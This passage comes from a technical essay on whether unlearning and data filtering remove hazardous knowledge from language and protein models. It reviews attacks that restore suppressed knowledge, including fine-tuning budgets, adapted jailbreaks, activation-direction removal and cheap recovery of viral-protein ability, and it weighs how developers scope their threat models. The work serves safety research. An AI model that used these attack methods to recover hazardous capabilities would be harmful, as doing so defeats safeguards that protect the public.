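If the loss stays low between the weights of the unlearned model and those of the original, an attacker's fine-tuning may move the model back towards the original. A steep rise in loss between the two forms a barrier. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed unlearning methods that push the weights far from the original or create such a barrier. On their classifiers, these methods resisted relearning better than earlier ones.

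Large changes to the weights can also damage a model's other knowledge, and the random-noise test in *Distance Is Not Enough* showed that distance alone doesn't guarantee protection. Still, Siddiqui and colleagues' approach has the advantage of not depending on guesses about the attacker's learning rate or optimiser.

### Training a fresh model on the outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher has unlearned a topic but still holds the knowledge in its weights. If the student starts from random weights, it receives only what the teacher shows. In the usual form of distillation, the student's weights $\phi$ minimise

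$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right],$$

where $p_T$ and $p_\phi$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token after the text $x$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart they are.

Lee and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 on two small problems: making a model forget Korean but keep English, and making a model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Their first experiment shows why the random start matters. They trained an "oracle" model without the material to be forgotten, then fine-tuned a fully trained model until its outputs nearly matched the oracle's. This is about as well as unlearning can do if its only aim is to match the oracle's outputs. Yet when they trained both models on the forgotten material, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster than the oracle. A student that began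 with random weights and learned from the same oracle did not have this advantage.

They then distilled models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The students did worse when the teacher's suppression was weak. After RMU on the arithmetic problem, for example, the student relearned quickly because the teacher's outputs still contained enough of the skill for the student to learn it.

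Such leaks can occur even on harmless text. For example, a company might have data centres in two towns, and a developer might want a model to forget one of them. A filter would leave in a harmless sentence about the other town. But a teacher that knows about both towns will give both a high probability when it predicts the end of that sentence, and the student will learn both. Filtering the text is therefore not always enough if the teacher has not unlearned the topic.

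The attacks in these tests lasted 500 steps and used 8 million tokens for the language problem and 2 million for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues reported the best of nine learning rates. The arithmetic attack brought even the oracle to 50%, so some of its effect was new learning. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, since the largest models had only 500 million parameters.

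Full distillation is expensive because the student has to learn everything else again as well. Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise by damaging the unlearned model with random noise and then distilling its old behaviour back into it. In simplified form, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\,\mathbf{n},$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is a set of random weights. With $\alpha = 0$ the model stays as it was, and with $\alpha = 1$ it starts afresh. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer. To get about half the robustness of a model trained on filtered data, they needed about 30% of the compute for training from scratch. This would be a high price for a large model, although noise aimed at the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge might reduce it.

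Unlearning has the practical advantage of needing few labelled examples, less than 0.01% of the training data in the language experiment. The saving over filtering may be small, though, because a developer who filters can label a small sample of documents, train a classifier on it and use the classifier to label the rest.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove the hazardous text before training, which in effect produces the retrained baseline. If the filter caught everything relevant, the model has no hidden knowledge to recover, and an attacker has to teach it the material from scratch.

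O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data for language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of 6,178 terms from hazardous biology papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. The strict version of the filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. In the looser version, a classifier re-examined the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filter used less than 1% of the compute for training the model, but in tests of the term list, roughly half the flagged documents were not about the target topic.

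Many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% by chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%, so filtering removed about half the advantage over guessing. On a harder test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models scored close to chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

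Their attacker had the WMDP forget set, 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, the method that grew out of RMU. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. This is good evidence that the knowledge was not just suppressed in the filtered models.

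Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text from any source, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned them first and then supplied the passage.

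O'Brien and colleagues also tried to mislead the model by adding false biology to its training data. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and in many tests it raised the hazardous-knowledge score. They suspect that the invented papers still made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it guess. Filtering also did not work well against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. They suggest that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, rather than general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere.

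In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This reduced the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. In both studies, a filtered model could still score above chance on some tests before any attack.

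### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences the way ordinary language models learn from text. They help researchers design proteins, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers often publish the models' weights, so some have tried to make the models safer by leaving viral sequences out of the training data.

The AI company Scale, Princeton University and others tested filtered models and found that harmful knowledge may persist in their hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. However, if a developer publishes only a filtered model, evaluators have no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they can't tell how much ability the filtering removed or how much an attack restores.

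Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained filtered and unfiltered versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the sequences. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9%.

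They tested how well each model could fill in hidden amino acids and predict the effects of mutations. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. The effect of filtering was greater in larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the one trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for mutations in other proteins.

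At 3 billion parameters, most of the drop in performance on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses. Filtering hardly affected how well the model predicted mutations in influenza and its relatives. An average over all viruses can therefore hide how little filtering affects performance on a particular pathogen.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. Within 5,000 steps, the models almost fully recovered their performance on viral proteins but did slightly worse on non-viral ones. Larger models needed more compute, but even the largest needed only 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. At 4 dollars an hour, this costs 47 to 79 dollars.

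The attack is a realistic test of the threat, because most of the relevant sequences are public and anyone with the weights can use them. Maiwald and colleagues came closer to measuring what the filter had left behind when they fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, with the average correlation rising from 0.141 to 0.214, but the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. Data that the filter allows can thus supply some, but not all, of what a model needs to make predictions about viral proteins.

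The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against an attacker with modest resources and access to the data. They also think the rising cost of recovery could become a serious obstacle to attacks on much larger models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure ability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

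In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues report that their language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same 10,000 steps less favourably, as the most it takes to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars. The two accounts disagree about how much knowledge the attack restored. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

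In their view, good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material might take more expertise. The difficulty of getting data could protect a language model that lacks specialised weapons knowledge, but it offers little protection for a protein model when the missing sequences are in public databases.

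### Knowledge in removable modules

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs advanced virology. Training a second model for such users would double the cost. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method for avoiding this problem, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

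GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each hazardous topic. On general text, the model learns in the usual way. On text about topic $k$, the model can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but training changes only the module for that topic:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{general}} = 0, \qquad \Delta\theta_k = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_k} L,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, in the simplest form of the update. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the virology module. The developer can delete the module before release, or keep it for trusted users. With four topics, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model.

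The researchers first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic. Removing a module had almost the same effect as training a separate model without that topic. They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering the training data did, without harming general performance. After a module was deleted, the model also resisted fine-tuning on a small amount of malicious data about as well as a model trained on filtered data, while a model with ordinary unlearning quickly regained the removed knowledge.

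The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and getting round it became relatively harder as the models grew. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out useful or dangerous tasks. They haven't tested GRAM at the scale of the most capable models, and Anthropic has not used it in any of its products and is not sure it ever will. Some hazardous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

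GRAM can match filtering but is not known to exceed it, so an attacker with enough data could presumably teach the missing topic to a GRAM model too. The developer would also have to guard the complete model against theft, as with the original copy of an unlearned model.

### How much the attacker may spend

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying a safe. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Nobody takes this to mean the safe can't be opened, because the rating is limited to those tools and that time. The table gives the nearest equivalents to such a rating for the methods above, except the image classifiers.

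| Method | Attacker's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, larger claim quoted by Qi and colleagues | 5,000 steps | Broken in runs of 1,000 steps |
| TAR, example in Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 steps | Reported to resist; doubtful after the tests by Qi and colleagues |
| RepNoise | Up to 10,000 harmful examples, at moderate learning rates | Broken by repeating the same attack |
| Distillation | 500 steps, up to 8 million tokens | Better than ordinary unlearning, sometimes close to filtering |
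| Filtered language models, O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Reported to resist; Maiwald and colleagues count this budget as enough for recovery |
| Filtered protein models, Maiwald and colleagues | 5,000 steps, 1.3 billion tokens | Almost full recovery for less than $80 |
| GRAM, Anthropic | A small amount of malicious data | About as resistant as filtering |

Step counts are a poor way to compare these budgets because the number of examples per step varies. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 20 times as many steps as the longest attack they list for Tamirisa and colleagues, but it used 16 examples per step, compared with up to 128. In total, it processed 160,000 examples, compared with at most 64,000, a difference of only 2.5 times.

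Dollar cost is easier to interpret, though the estimates of 50 and 80 dollars leave out the work of finding data and the skill needed to run the training. These budgets are also far below the upper limit that Tamirisa and colleagues set, which is an attacker with the budget for a significant fraction of the original training. The attack on the filtered language models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used to train them. An attack with a hundred times as many tokens would still use only about 6% of the original training compute, and none of these tests covers an attack of that size.

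## When narrowing the threat model is legitimate

No safeguard inside a model stops every attacker, because someone with enough data and computing power can train a comparable model from scratch. Every developer therefore has to exclude some attackers from their threat model, and Li and colleagues did nothing unusual when they excluded customers who fine-tune a model after RMU. Critics can still dispute whether a particular exclusion is fair. Security researchers have argued about such exclusions before, first for ciphers and later for image classifiers.

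### Precedents from security research

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military field ciphers. One was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Another was that correspondents should be able to change the key whenever they liked. Cryptographers still design systems assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key, and they call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle.

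For unlearning, the principle means that developers should expect attackers to know the method, so it was reasonable for Hu and colleagues to give their attacker the number of the layer that RMU had altered. The principle still allows a defender to keep something secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that in machine learning the secret must be easy to replace after a leak, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system.

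The weights of a closed model don't meet the condition about replacement. An army that loses a key can switch to a new one, and the old key won't open later messages. A company that loses its weights can train new ones, but the thief's copy still holds whatever knowledge unlearning left in it. A company may reasonably assume that attackers don't have the weights, but it can't repair the damage if they get them even once.

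Carlini and colleagues were writing about adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model err. Typically, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph slightly and an image classifier then mislabels it. One common measure of robustness is the worst loss that such a change can cause:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image with the correct label $y$, $x'$ the altered image, $D$ a measure of distance and $L$ the loss. The limit $\epsilon$ is part of the threat model, and the maximum has no definite value without it.

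Unlearning has a counterpart. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that a threat model allows, and $\text{Acc}_F(a(M_U))$ the accuracy on forgotten material that attack $a$ gets from the unlearned model $M_U$. The claim of robustness concerns

$$m(\mathcal{A}) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{Acc}_F(a(M_U)).$$

If $\mathcal{A}$ contains every possible attack, it includes teaching the model the answers, and $m(\mathcal{A})$ is close to 100% for any method. If the developers never define $\mathcal{A}$, no attack can refute their claim, because they can always say the attack was not in $\mathcal{A}$. This is why Carlini and colleagues write that defences without a threat model are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

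They also give a rule for critics. Suppose developers promise that a defence will withstand changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, and a critic defeats it with changes that are small on a different measure. This is useful research, since the defence may be of limited use in practice, but the result "is not a break of the defense". This rule is the best support in the security literature for the out-of-threat-model reply. Under it, a relearning attack does not refute the claim made for RMU about customers who can only send prompts.

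*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested each defence under the threat model stated in that defence's own paper. It examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network, and left out one that claimed only to resist attackers without that access. An attacker normally finds inputs that fool the network by following the gradient of the loss. Seven of the nine defences depended on making the gradient missing, random or useless, which stopped the usual search but did not eliminate those inputs. By estimating the gradient in other ways, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

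But a defence can have a precise scope that matches no real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed well over fifty papers that gave the attacker a random image and allowed only a small change to it. They could not find a real product where an attacker would need a change that nobody could notice. The papers mentioned real-world examples only occasionally, and perhaps the most common was a stop sign that an attacker subtly alters to confuse self-driving cars. The attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

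Gilmer and colleagues ask developers to describe at least one realistic case where their rules apply, but don't ask for perfect security. They praise a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues built against one trick spammers were using at the time, deliberately misspelling suspicious words. Companies also use statistical malware detectors that a determined attacker can fool, because the detectors catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers. An unlearning method that stops only unskilled users of a chat window could be worthwhile for the same reason.

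Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, adds that research on small alterations can be useful basic science even if no attacker would use them. Critics who use fine-tuning to find out what a model's weights contain can defend their work the same way.

### Five tests

None of these papers says when a developer may narrow a threat model. The five questions below are a proposal that combines their arguments with the evidence on unlearning, not an accepted standard.

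A limit on the threat model counts for more if the developers stated it before the attack, because an attack within that limit could then have proved them wrong. After a successful attack, they can always draw a limit that excludes it. Two of the nine ICLR papers show the difference. Guo and colleagues had proposed several defences, including rebuilding an image from patches of clean ones. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest defence to 0%, then noted after correspondence with its developers that it might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how the rebuilding worked. Ma and colleagues had argued that their method of detecting adversarial examples was hard to evade, but said in correspondence that they had not intended it as a defence.

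Narrower claims like these may be true, but they are new and need new tests. Narrowing a claim late is honest if the developers also withdraw the old one. Carlini and colleagues advise that if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced it to 80%, other papers should report 80%.

One test is whether the headline claims stay within the narrowed threat model, because a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights may read only the title, the abstract or an announcement. Carlini and colleagues recommend broader tests for a defence that claims general robustness than for one that names a single kind of attack. A developer who says that a method removes hazardous knowledge therefore invites fine-tuning tests, even if a later section excludes them. Modest claims are also more likely to hold up when tested. Na and colleagues claimed only about 16% accuracy for their image classifier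 under attack, and when Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, they did not count the defence as broken.

*Does the deployment keep the excluded attackers out?* Madry and colleagues had built a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within their threat model, which allowed only small changes to each pixel. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and changed the background while leaving the digits legible, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a random line across the image, and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter would have no reason to limit themselves to small pixel changes.

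Excluding fine-tuning from the threat model for unlearning makes sense only where the provider can prevent fine-tuning or unlearns again afterwards. Limits on the attacker's compute need particular care. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. By that standard, a limit of 500 fine-tuning steps is artificial, because anyone who can run 500 can run more. A limit on data may be more realistic, since hazardous text can take money and expertise to collect.

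The method should hold against every attacker inside the scope. If the scope allows any prompt, testing a fixed list of rewordings is not enough. The attacker should know the defence and adapt to it. Developers are also poor judges of which attacks are too difficult. As a defence, Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded images before classifying them, and their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over a larger number of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging the gradient over random choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

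Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it against another. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing for this with a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible. An attacker could develop the adapted jailbreak of Łucki and colleagues on an open model treated with RMU, then use it against the company's model. That would fall within the scope that Li and colleagues set, because the attacker never accesses the company's weights.

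*Does unlearning add anything over cheaper measures?* A provider can train a model to refuse hazardous questions or put a filter around it. Łucki and colleagues trained a version of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the same topics, so unlearning can be compared directly with refusal training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Before any of this training, the model scored 64.4 on the WMDP biology questions and 58.1 on MMLU.

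| Test | RMU | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, no attack | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| WMDP biology, after an adapted jailbreak | 53.9 | 49.0 |
| WMDP biology, after removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| WMDP biology, after deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 49.7 |

RMU did not resist any of these attacks better than refusal training, but it did much less damage to the model's general ability, which matters to a provider with paying customers. A malicious user may also gain less from the RMU model than the attack results suggest. With some of the jailbreak texts, the model could hold a conversation again, but its answers to the hazardous questions were often wrong and overconfident.

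Filters are another alternative. Łucki and colleagues report that Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO) outperforms the other methods on WMDP. ECO does not change the model's weights. When a separate detector finds the forbidden topic in a prompt, the system adds noise to the prompt before the model processes it.

Unlearning can be worth having even if it doesn't outperform a filter. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for combining controls on the training data, the model's weights and the deployed system, because each fails in different ways. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the two fail on the same prompts. Suppose that a filter misses 10% of hazardous requests and the unlearned model answers 20%. If the failures are independent, 2% get through both. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the unlearning, 10% still get through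 and unlearning adds nothing. RMU may be closer to the second case, because it disrupts the model only when the text looks hazardous. The adapted jailbreak was designed to stop the model from recognising the topic, and the same method might also fool a filter.

Any benefit also has to outweigh the cost to ordinary users. Suppose that a defence lowers accuracy by $c$ points in normal use and raises it by $b$ points under attack, and that a share $p$ of all inputs comes from attackers. The defence improves average accuracy if $pb > (1-p)c$, which means

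$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one image defence was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. For hazardous knowledge, a developer would have to count a successful attack as far worse than a wrong answer to a student, so that threshold would be much lower.

### The tests applied to four methods

The table applies these questions to RMU, *Who's Harry Potter?*, TAR as the main example of tamper-resistance training, and pretraining data filtering. The last row gives a judgment of how well the reply that an attack falls outside the threat model would work for each. Only RMU's developers are known to have made this reply.

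| Question | RMU | *Who's Harry Potter?* | TAR | Pretraining data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developers state the scope first? | Yes. Their paper excluded later fine-tuning and showed that it restored the knowledge. | Partly. They warned that their prompts might miss adversarial ones, but named no attacker. | Mostly. They gave access and budget, but versions of the paper differ on the number of steps. | Yes. O'Brien and colleagues gave the attacker's data, steps and tokens. |
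| Do the headline claims stay within it? | Partly. The title promises to reduce malicious use, but the paper and the announcement also claim that the knowledge is missing. | Partly. The title says "approximate", but the paper reports that the model lost its knowledge of the novels. | No. "Tamper-resistant" sets no limit, and the developers gave the failure against LoRA little emphasis. | Mostly. The claim of resistance comes with a budget. |
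| Does deployment keep other attackers out? | Yes for a closed model if the provider unlearns last. No for open weights. | No. Anyone can fine-tune the published model. | No. Anyone with the weights can train for longer. | Partly. Weapons texts may be hard to collect, but viral protein sequences are public. |
| Does it hold inside the scope? | Unsettled. Many rewordings failed, but an adapted jailbreak worked on a model whose weights were available. | No. Even ordinary questions drew out a few facts. | Probably not. Repeats of the developers' own attacks recovered most of the biology score, in runs of 1,000 steps. | Partly. The language models held up well, but the protein models recovered almost fully. |
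| Does it add to cheaper measures? | Unsettled. It damages the model less than refusal training did, but has no clear advantage against prompts. | Not shown. A filter on a hosted model's replies might do as much. | A little. It defeats some careless attacks. | Yes for open weights, where users can remove refusals and filters. |
| Would the reply succeed? | Yes for the claim about closed models. No for the claim of removal. | Hardly. There is no stated scope to appeal to. | No. The most damaging attacks used the access that the paper allows. | Largely for language models, much less for protein models. |

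The verdict on RMU is mixed because its developers claimed both that it protects a closed model and that the knowledge is missing. If they had made just the first claim, they would have needed to show only that jailbreaks also fail.

The verdict on *Who's Harry Potter?* is harsher than the paper deserves as research. Eldan and Russinovich offered an early demonstration and published the model so that others could look for leaks, which is what Carlini and colleagues ask of developers. The low marks mean only that anyone relying on the method could not use a threat model to dismiss the relearning results. The purpose of unlearning also matters, because a rights holder may care whether the novels still influence the weights, and restricting who can use the model does not resolve that concern.

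For TAR, the smaller number of steps in one version of the paper could be a fair correction of the larger claim, but the correction would still need a reason why attackers would stop at 500 steps. More broadly, Siddiqui and colleagues argue in their position paper that this kind of training makes a model robust only to attackers as strong as the simulated one, and that small changes to an attack's settings can defeat it.

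Data filtering does best, but it depends on finding nearly all the relevant text, and it does not stop someone who puts a hazardous document in the prompt. Excluding that attacker from the threat model is reasonable if the main danger is a novice who has no such document, but less so if the model has a search tool and could fetch the document itself.

### What critics owe in return

A critic who says that fine-tuning recovered knowledge has to rule out that it taught the model that knowledge anew. Łucki and colleagues account for this by counting unlearning as a failure if someone can recover significant accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data that shares little or no information with the forgotten material. Under this criterion, fine-tuning on the hazardous papers themselves would be weak evidence that unlearning had failed.

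Researchers also need to check that a new attack works at all. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on a deliberately insecure model. For relearning, that would be a model known to hold the knowledge in hidden form, such as the one in which Deeb and Roger froze the layers that stored the birthdays. Researchers can also run the attack on the retrained baseline, which never had the knowledge, to check that it doesn't falsely indicate hidden knowledge.

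Critics should try the strongest attack they can, but choosing the best result has a pitfall on multiple-choice tests. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an example as broken if any of several attacks succeeds on it. With four options per question, $k$ independent guesses include the right answer with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k.$$

Ten attacks on a model that knows nothing would "recover" about 94% of the answers. A critic can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the best attack and another to score it. Łucki and colleagues nearly did this when they tuned their jailbreak on only six WMDP questions and then scored it on the benchmark.

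Weak attacks cause the opposite error. When a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker, Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of incomplete testing. It occurs in Hu and colleagues' results on RMU, where the attacker who knew which layer RMU had altered reached only 40.3% on the multiple-choice questions, while the one who did not know reached 48.1%. The better-informed attacker could have ignored the extra information and used the same attack, so its best possible score is at least 48.1%.

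Critics should also state the access they assume, especially where it differs from what the developers assumed. Athalye and colleagues ask for this because readers may otherwise think that an attack has refuted the original claim. Łucki and colleagues do this well, stating that they have access to the weights and to the original model or an equivalent, that RMU's developers assumed neither kind of access, and that they aim to find out whether unlearning removed the knowledge from the weights.

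Their conclusion that unlearning may have no practical benefits over safety training is harder to defend in full, because most of their evidence comes from attacks that a customer of a closed model could not carry out. An attack that works with access to the weights does not show that an attacker could succeed with prompts, so RMU could be useless for an open model and still worth using on a closed one. To show that it is useless on a closed model too, a critic would have to defeat it with prompts, or find that refusal training resists prompts just as well without harming the model's other abilities more.

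### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used "unlearning" in the same way. Barez and colleagues use it in two ways in a single paper. Their abstract describes unlearning as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress" knowledge, while their formal statement of the goal says the system should no longer "exhibit or retain" it. RMU would meet only the first description.

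One reason to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal is that Bourtoule and colleagues defined it by comparison with a model that had never seen the data, and people who ask a company to erase their records expect the same. Another is that if hiding knowledge is enough, it becomes hard to distinguish unlearning from older safeguards. ECO's developers, for example, define success by the model's outputs. Łucki and colleagues accept that ECO performs very well on WMDP, but argue that a detector that adds noise to a prompt is no different in principle from a filter that returns a refusal. The protection then depends on the detector, and they suggest that an attacker might fool it by putting spaces between the letters of a word, although they did not test this.

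A reader who hears that a model has unlearned virology may conclude that it is safe to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning, while one who hears that it has been trained to fail on virology questions is more likely to ask what happens after further training. Developers benefit from the stronger impression, so it is fair to expect them to justify it.

One argument for using "unlearning" in the broader sense is that researchers already do. Approximate unlearning has long meant coming close to the retrained baseline, often in outputs alone. Nobody has a reliable way to confirm that knowledge has left the weights of a large model, and Deeb and Roger found no method that removed much of what models had learned in their original training. If only proven removal counted, the word would apply to almost nothing that researchers now do with language models. People use "forget" broadly in ordinary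 speech too. Those who have forgotten a language often relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it, and we still say they had forgotten it.

Advocates of the broader use can add that the standard should depend on the purpose. If the aim is to keep weapons knowledge from the users of a hosted model, the standard should be whether those users can get it. A company could improve safety more by spending money on better protection against jailbreaks than on removing the last traces from weights that no outsider will ever see.

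The broader use of "unlearning" is defensible in a technical paper that defines the word and names its attacker. The narrower use is safer in titles, announcements and anything a regulator might read, because those readers will probably take the word to mean that the knowledge is gone. A developer can avoid the problem by writing "suppression" or "circuit breaking", which a member of the WMDP team thought might be a better name for RMU. Siddiqui and colleagues offer "capability control", which covers both inhibiting an ability and erasing it. But they also require that nobody can elicit the ability, even in adversarial use, so a developer who adopts their term still has to specify the adversary and its access.
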